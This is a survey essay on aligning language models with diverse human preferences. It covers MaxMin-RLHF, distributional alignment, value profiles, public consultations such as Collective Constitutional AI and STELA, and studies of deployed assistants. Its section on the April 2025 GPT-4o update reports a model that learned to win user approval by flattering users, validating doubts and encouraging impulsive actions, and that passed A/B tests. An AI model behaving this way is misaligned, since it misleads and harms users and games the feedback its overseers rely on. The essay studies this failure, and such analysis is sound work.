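A developer who can't find out who is asking must still choose one way of answering. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes to choose the one that is best for whichever group does worst. It fits a separate reward function $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

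The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which the paper takes from the economist Amartya Sen. A group's size has no effect on the objective, so a majority can't outvote a minority.

Suppose the two groups are calm and distressed people, the reward functions match the true benefits, and the drift penalty is negligible. If the model offers sympathy with probability $s$, calm people gain $1-s$ on average and distressed people gain $10s$. The lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, at $s = 1/11$, so the model offers sympathy 9% of the time and each group averages 0.91. This is better for distressed people than standard RLHF, which gives them nothing, but always offering sympathy would raise the overall average to 2.0. The rule stops at 9% because distressed people benefit so much from sympathy that a small chance of it raises their average to that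 of calm people.

The answer also depends on the scale of the rewards, which comparisons don't supply. If the fitted reward functions set both gains to 1, the same rule offers sympathy half the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under a rule of this kind. Newer work, such as Brodkey and colleagues' 2026 method, has also moved toward giving each group its own answers.

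### Several acceptable answers

Personalisation and worst-off training can both still settle on one best answer to a prompt. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that this is a mistake. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to locally relevant prompts. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept as many as they liked, whereas an ordinary comparison would have forced them to choose one. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support.

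Their example of the problem is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, while Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. The date that seems natural to a person may depend on where in the country they live.

The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and random acceptance at that rate would have given two or more answers a majority on about 80% of prompts. The figure therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but not that they agreed about which ones. The written justifications are better evidence. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, for instance, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that balanced moral principle against career obligations.

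Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, and their claim that a single reward must discard every answer but one is too strong. A reward model can give two answers the same score, and the trained model can then produce either. The risk comes from a weak drift penalty, which lets training magnify small gaps in score. In many cases, mentioning both dates is also an easier solution.

### Matching a population's spread of answers

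Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a model to reproduce the whole spread of people's answers. The data came from OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. On one question about government priorities, for example, 53.8% of respondents called more spending on education a top priority and 3.9% said it should not happen. If $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of people who choose option $v$ and $Q(v \mid x)$ is the model's probability of choosing it, training minimises

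$$-\sum_x \sum_v P(v \mid x)\log Q(v \mid x)$$

This is smallest when the two distributions are identical. Jo measured the remaining difference by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much probability is misplaced and how far it has to move along the answer scale. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one topic usually helped with others. For instance, training on questions about politics or COVID-19 improved the match on trust in institutions.

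After training on the surveys, the model did worse on a test of general knowledge. Jo also trained a copy on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people respond to each question. That copy did better on general knowledge, but about a third of its short stories broke off early and its jokes stopped before the punchline. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less prone to these side effects.

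Matching a population is useful for predicting survey results but much less useful for answering one person. A model that matched the raters in the stress example would offer sympathy to a random 20% of people, so a distressed person would get it one time in five. The average benefit would be 1.04, which is better than always giving advice but far below the 2.8 achieved when the model knows each person's state.

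### Steering with a profile of values

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, profile a person or group by how strongly they hold values such as benevolence or security, rather than by their choices, and instruct a model to answer accordingly. Most of their experiments used prompts without RLHF, and so show how far existing models can adapt without further training.

The tests covered ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 32 values. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash moved a long way towards or against a value on request. Claude 4 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi-4 barely moved against benevolence, even when the prompt asked for strong rejection. A developer may well want that resistance, but it means that the same value profile has different effects in different models. When a prompt set targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive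 target dominated, and the values the model was supposed to reject mostly weakened without being rejected.

Kim and colleagues also built value profiles for 22 American demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA data, and had three models predict each group's most common answers. The profiles raised average accuracy by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points compared with just naming the group. The effect varied across groups. Phi-4's accuracy, for example, rose from 44.5% to 57.4% on religious groups but fell from 60.3% to 57.2% on regional groups.

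The approach assumes that values are stable across situations and are therefore a better target than changeable preferences. Arzberger and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view. A profile that lists benevolence and security would be the same for a person on a calm day and a terrible one, so a model couldn't use it to work out which reply to the request about stress they need today. The profile might still help with questions on which someone's priorities change little from week to week.

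### Simulated users and AI judges

Few of these experiments involved real people at both ends, in training and in evaluation.

| Study | What the researchers trained | Source of the preferences | Source of the final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Seven chat models, 1–14 billion parameters | 1,095 people | GPT-4o-mini |
| Pitis and colleagues | A 7-billion-parameter reward model | Mostly GPT-4 Turbo | Mostly GPT-4 Turbo's labels |
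| Poddar and colleagues | Reward models of up to 7 billion parameters | Simulated users | The same simulated users |
| Jo | A 1-billion-parameter model | Survey and game-show answers | The same kinds of answers |
| Kim and colleagues | No chat model in the main tests | Survey answers, for the group profiles | Another language model, and survey answers |

With simulated users, researchers know the right answer, so they can check that a method works at all. But a simulated user who always prefers honesty has the kind of fixed preference that the method assumes, so success with such users can't show that real people are equally consistent. The evidence on repeated ratings suggests that many aren't.

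AI judges have a different weakness, which is that they often disagree with one another. Kim and colleagues asked several language models to rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value. For 48% of the texts, some models gave a positive score and others a negative one. When the models ranked the texts against one another instead, this fell to 29%. Ali and colleagues relied on a single model's direct ratings of toxicity. Toxicity is probably easier to judge than support for a value, but Kim and colleagues' result is still a reason to be cautious about that method.

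A more accurate reward model may also fail to produce a better chatbot. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is designed to check for this problem. Each test item has a question, a user's profile and two answers, one that respects the points this user cares about and one that violates them. The researchers score reward models on these items, then use them to select answers or train chatbots, and check whether the highest-scoring reward models also produce the best results. A fuller check would also ask the users themselves, preferably after they have acted on an answer.

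### Objections to personalisation

Arzberger and colleagues warn that personalisation can trap people among views they already hold. Someone who prefers answers that blame immigrants would get more of them, and would then choose among answers that mostly agree with them. A reward model trained on immediate choices can't distinguish between people who benefit from an answer and people who merely enjoy agreement. None of the experiments above followed real users over months, so we can't judge from them how strong this effect is.

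One reply is that a single model for everyone narrows opinion too. Zhang and colleagues found that different models gave much more similar answers than people wanted, and a shared model spreads one outlook to all its users. This is a fair objection to a shared model, but personalised agreement can still do harm. A better reply is to limit what the model personalises. A reward model could use a person's profile to choose tone, length, or whether comfort comes before advice, while everyone gets the same facts. On public questions where several answers have support, the model could give every user more than one. The line between style and substance isn't always clear, since the choice of which facts to mention first is partly about tone and partly political.

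Kim and colleagues warn that value profiles may give a skewed picture of demographic or cultural groups. Even an accurate profile describes a group's most common answers, and a particular member may share none of them. Agreement was low within every group in Ali and colleagues' study, which suggests that this would happen often. People's own choices or statements are a better basis for personalisation than their race or religion.

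They are also more private. Poddar and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs only a few choices and no personal information, but its encoder infers what kind of person made those choices, so its output is personal information even if nobody can read it. In Pitis and colleagues' experiment, two choices were enough to improve predictions, which suggests how little data is needed. Kim and colleagues recognize the danger and forbid using their tools for surveillance or political manipulation, but the ban can't prevent such uses.

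The privacy risk depends on what the system has to store. Distress is more sensitive than a liking for short answers, but it is relevant for only a few hours, so the system can use it for the conversation in which the user mentions it and then delete it. Lasting preferences are more useful if the system keeps them. A written profile has an advantage over a list of numbers for this purpose, because the user can read it, correct it or refuse to have one. Someone in distress may still prefer not to mention it, and will then get the same answer as a user the system has no information about.

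## Public consultations and deployed assistants

Somebody has to write the rules that apply to all of an assistant's users, however well it adapts to each one. Since late 2022, AI developers and outside researchers have run several public consultations on what those rules should be.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about a thousand Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the resulting rules. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the model in *Collective Constitutional AI* and believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public in this way.

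A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and geography, though it couldn't track race. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements at the start as examples. Participants contributed 1,127 more, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests that this kind of training can't meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

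Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the share of each group $g$ that agrees:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement supported by 95% of one group and 60% of the other scores 0.57 regardless of the groups' sizes, so a large group can't outvote a small one. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The cut-off was 0.723, the score of a statement that about 85% of each group supports.

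Chance probably decided many cases near that cut-off. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 139 per statement. If each statement's votes came equally from the two groups, a score near the cut-off has a margin of error of about 0.1. The median statement scored 0.70.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of AI feedback, such instructions guide the model that compares the answers. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness.

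About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The two models did equally well on mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. This may be partly because the public model was readier to withhold judgement, since it also declined more often to answer questions about political opinions. Only one model was trained on each constitution, so it is hard to know how much the scores would vary between training runs.

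Raters also compared the two models for harm. The scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to the higher-scoring model winning about 53% of comparisons. The score is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The models differed most clearly on prompts that the researchers had written to bring out differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer.

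Participants never saw a chatbot's answer, so their votes are stated judgements. Under the constitution they produced, a model should choose the response that is "most friendly" and also the one that gives "clear and concise answers". For the request for help with stress, the first principle could justify sympathy and the second a short list of steps. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such conflicts to the model.

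Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that looking for broad agreement favours vague statements. One of their examples from the public exercise is "The AI should always do the right thing". Two people can both vote for that statement and still disagree about every answer the AI gives, so agreement on wording is far from enough for an overlapping consensus.

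### Moral graph elicitation

Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 Americans to learn what people think matters in a specific situation. Each participant chose one of three requests to a chatbot. The requests came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. When someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about a time they had lived by the underlying value or a person they admired for it. The interview ended with a "values card", a short list of what the participant pays attention to when making such a choice. One card for the abortion request was about encouraging the girl to make her own choice without pushing any other agenda, and another was about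 helping her find people in her life with more experience.

To reconcile the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and asked participants whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, they linked the first value to the second, producing a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links. They ranked the values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages in which support passes along links, much as in Kirk and colleagues' ranking of models. If some people consider A wiser than B and others consider D wiser than A, D gains from both judgements.

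The value "Informed Autonomy" was the most common among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues think this suggests the method can bring out experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand. The result is promising, but it comes from a single value that appeared in about 13 conversations.

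The researchers had GPT-4 write the stories to make each change seem a plausible gain in wisdom. This is a weakness, because participants may have agreed due to the story's persuasiveness. Showing other people the same change in reverse would test this. Each participant also judged only three stories, so each link received at most 15 judgements on average.

Klingefjord and colleagues found that participants endorsed 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other scenarios. They conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But the two rates would also be similar if the cards were too general to distinguish one situation from another, which is the fault the researchers find with constitutions.

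Still, the format suits the request about stress. Each link applies to a context, such as "When advising someone in distress", and the researchers say a different value may apply if a user starts to panic partway through a conversation. A model that recognised distress could look up what people think matters in that situation. It would mostly find stated judgements, because most participants imagine the situation rather than live through it. The women who had considered an abortion were closer to a situated judgement, since they could remember what had helped. Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph, but left that for later work.

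### STELA's focus groups

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) began with chatbot answers and with people whom developers seldom consult. Its researchers, from Google DeepMind, held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, African Americans, Latina/o/x people and Southeast Asians. Experts on abusive speech listed themes for each group, and the researchers used one chatbot to provoke another into conversations about them. They then picked ambiguous conversations, which participants rated before and after discussing them together.

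In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says they would probably be eligible, then reverses its answer when told that they have worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant worried that an answer like this could discourage someone for whom cost was a serious obstacle.

Two researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked them against what participants had said. Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with the ones developers had published for three models. They classed 11% of STELA's rules under harmlessness, compared with 30% of Claude's and 73% of Llama 2's, even though they had chosen STELA's conversations for their potential to offend. Impartiality accounted for 21% of STELA's rules and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. The public constitution also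 put more weight on impartiality than Anthropic's did. The two exercises used very different methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that developers had underrated impartiality, at least for Americans.

Comparisons between the four communities are weaker. African American participants' comments produced proportionally more rules about humility than women's did, but the counts were small (five of 27 classifications against two of 21) and the groups had discussed different conversations.

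Turning reactions into rules also leaves out the situations that prompted them. After similar comments in three communities, the researchers wrote that a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. That is sensible in the scholarship conversation, but if read strictly, it could stop a model from guessing that someone who asks for help with stress wants comfort first.

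### OpenAI's comparison with its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on which reasonable people might differ, and the company compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implies. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All had to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

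Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, each with four answers. Three answers represented different opinions about how best to reply, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time.

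OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the reasoning model had already learned from data on human preferences. Some of the 80% agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than the Spec. Researchers could measure how much by having the model rank the answers without the Spec.

Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed with the Spec mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

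OpenAI tried two ways of turning these disagreements into changes. A researcher read the responses and drafted proposals. Separately, a reasoning model drafted proposals and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Automation can handle far more responses, but it may miss unstated circumstances that matter to someone in distress.

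OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others on principle or as impractical. Some disagreements led only to clearer wording, because participants wanted what the Spec already intended. Reviewers also weighed product plans, safety policy and risks that participants couldn't see from a single prompt. For example, a tailored political message may look harmless to the person rating it but be dangerous if a company lets anyone produce millions of them. Such risks are a good reason not to adopt every popular answer, but commercial interests could influence the same review. OpenAI released the participants' responses, so outsiders can check what participants wanted more easily than they can check why reviewers rejected it. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

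### Who decides what to adopt

| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | Who chose the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 Americans | General statements | Participants, by voting, after the researchers had moderated |
| Moral graph elicitation | 500 Americans | Values for one of three requests | Participants, by voting on stories written by GPT-4 |
| STELA | 44 people in four US communities | Sample conversations | Researchers, with checks by experts |
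| OpenAI's exercise | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four answers to each prompt | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

Participants had the least control in the exercise closest to a commercial product. Coyne's authority model requires developers to promise to be bound by the result, but no developer did so for a product. The people consulted supplied evidence, and the sponsor decided what to do with it. Even a sponsor with no stake in the outcome would have had to choose the prompts, the moderation rules and the cut-off.

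Newer efforts haven't given the public a binding vote either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that Anthropic is moving away from a simple list of principles, the format of the public constitution. Anthropic credits the new document to five named authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. In the acknowledgements, it thanks colleagues and external reviewers but doesn't mention a public vote. Votes on single sentences would also be harder to turn into a long document that explains its reasoning than into a list.

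Anthropic (2026) has since published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, about fifty times as many people as took part in the 2023 exercise. Its main findings concern AI in general. For instance, 64% feared job losses, and 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes. Those answers may help a company decide what to work on, but they are a poor guide to how an assistant should reply to a particular person. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

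### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Consultations ask people to imagine how an assistant should behave. Training on reactions from people using an assistant can produce unwanted behaviour, as OpenAI found in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

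OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

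A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss a combined effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.25 more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.1. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the share of candid answers after training is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/\beta}}$$

where $d$ is the candid answer's remaining lead. The share is 99% with none of the changes, 95% with one, 73% with two and 27% with all three. A developer who tested each change alone would see a drop of only four points each time.

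Most people presumably click thumbs-up or thumbs-down before they have acted on an answer. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message may welcome encouragement but regret the message the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Liang and colleagues' hindsight feedback follows the same reasoning.

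OpenAI's tests before release failed for a related reason. It ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the model. However, the test relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. None of the other tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its test results were good.

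After the failure, OpenAI promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to testers' impressions and planned an opt-in trial phase for users. It also said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users and that it would offer several. A choice of personalities would help people who prefer a different tone, but it could also bring sycophancy back, since some users would pick the most agreeable one.

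OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. In Arzberger and colleagues' terms, the situations had changed between design time and use time. How much each cause contributed is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, and nobody outside the company has the data to run one.

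### Values in Claude's conversations

Anthropic has studied ordinary use of its own assistant on a much larger scale. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read these conversations and labelled the values in them. A value was any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide a reply.

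"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 different values in Claude's replies. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in about 23% of conversations, and transparency in 17%, while most values were rare. Many values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology.

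To decide what counted as unusually common, the researchers compared the number of times a value appeared in a task, $O$, with the number $E$ they would expect if values and tasks were unrelated:

$$r = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E\,(1-p_v)(1-p_t)}}$$

Here $p_v$ and $p_t$ are the value's and the task's shares of the total. They treated any $r$ above 4.33 as significant. The measure is good at ruling out chance, but it doesn't show how much more common a value becomes. A value expected to appear 10 times that appears 50 times has an $r$ of about 13, and so does a value expected 1,000 times that appears about 1,400 times in a sample this size.

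The researchers also classified how Claude responded to users' values. It supported them in 43% of all conversations, or about two-thirds of the conversations in which the classifier found any such values. It resisted them in about 5% of all conversations, typically when someone wanted harmful content. It more often reframed what users had said in conversations about mental health and relationships, where the values it tended to express included "emotional validation".

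A reply labeled as emotional validation may have served a person under stress badly, even though the value seems right for the situation. The person may have needed practical help, or the reply may have confirmed a fear that it should have questioned. The April version of GPT-4o would probably have received many labels for warmth and support. Huang and colleagues found that in about 20% of its supportive responses, Claude repeated a value the user had expressed, and they leave open whether this was appropriate or sycophantic. To find out, someone would have to ask the users later or look at what happened to them.

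The comparison between tasks has no control group either. People who ask for relationship advice differ from people who ask about history, so the study can't separate Claude's response to a topic from its response to a person's circumstances. Researchers could test this by sending the same request with different details about the sender. Rare circumstances are even harder to study because, under the privacy rules, the software discards any feature that appears in only one or a few conversations.

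Using Claude to label its own replies may also have biased the results toward helpfulness. The researchers released the list of values and their frequencies but not the conversations, so outsiders can't relabel them. The researchers used rare labels such as "dominance" to find possible attempts to get around Claude's safeguards. Anthropic could also use the method to compare a new model with an old one.

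### Interviews in 24 countries

Outsiders who can't see a company's data can still talk to the people who use its models. For *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries about how people use language models in law, journalism and education. They found that people in poorer regions generally used the models for more ambitious tasks, while those in Europe, North America and Oceania were usually more cautious.

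The reason was often a shortage of lawyers, teachers or journalists, and people used a model to fill the gap. Wealthier places have such gaps too. In Singapore's small claims tribunals, where no lawyers take part, a chatbot helps people understand how to file documents. It saves them legal fees, but a wrong answer could make someone lose their claim, and there may be no professional to catch the mistake.

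Even among people with identical values, the best answer depends on what other help they have. Suppose a chatbot's advice on a legal claim is right 85% of the time, and that good advice has a value of 1 to the user and bad advice a value of −4. The advice is then worth 0.25 on average, so someone with no other source of help should want it. Someone with a lawyer whose help is worth 0.8 on average should prefer that the chatbot refer them to the lawyer. If all the annotators can afford lawyers, they may prefer "please consult a lawyer" in most comparisons, which would leave users who can't afford one without help.

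Access can vary just as much within a country. In Mexico, one teacher had students check ChatGPT's answers to mathematics and physics problems, while some schools had only one computer. Online consultations in English would miss many of the people in schools with one computer. Usage data would miss them too, because people without access to a chatbot don't generate any.

The 56 interviews span 24 countries, an average of fewer than three per country, so they can't establish how common any of these uses is. They also rely on people's own accounts rather than measured results. They are useful because they connect an answer with its consequences and with what the person would have done otherwise, neither of which is visible in a chat log.

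Popken and Raman also spoke to AI companies, and none said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. The companies mostly tested their models against their own policies, only some of which refer explicitly to human rights. A related paper by Raman, Chabot and Popken, *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, proposes a framework for evaluating models by the human rights risks they pose. For legal advice, such an evaluation could keep separate counts of the errors a lawyer would probably catch and the errors that would go straight to a tribunal.
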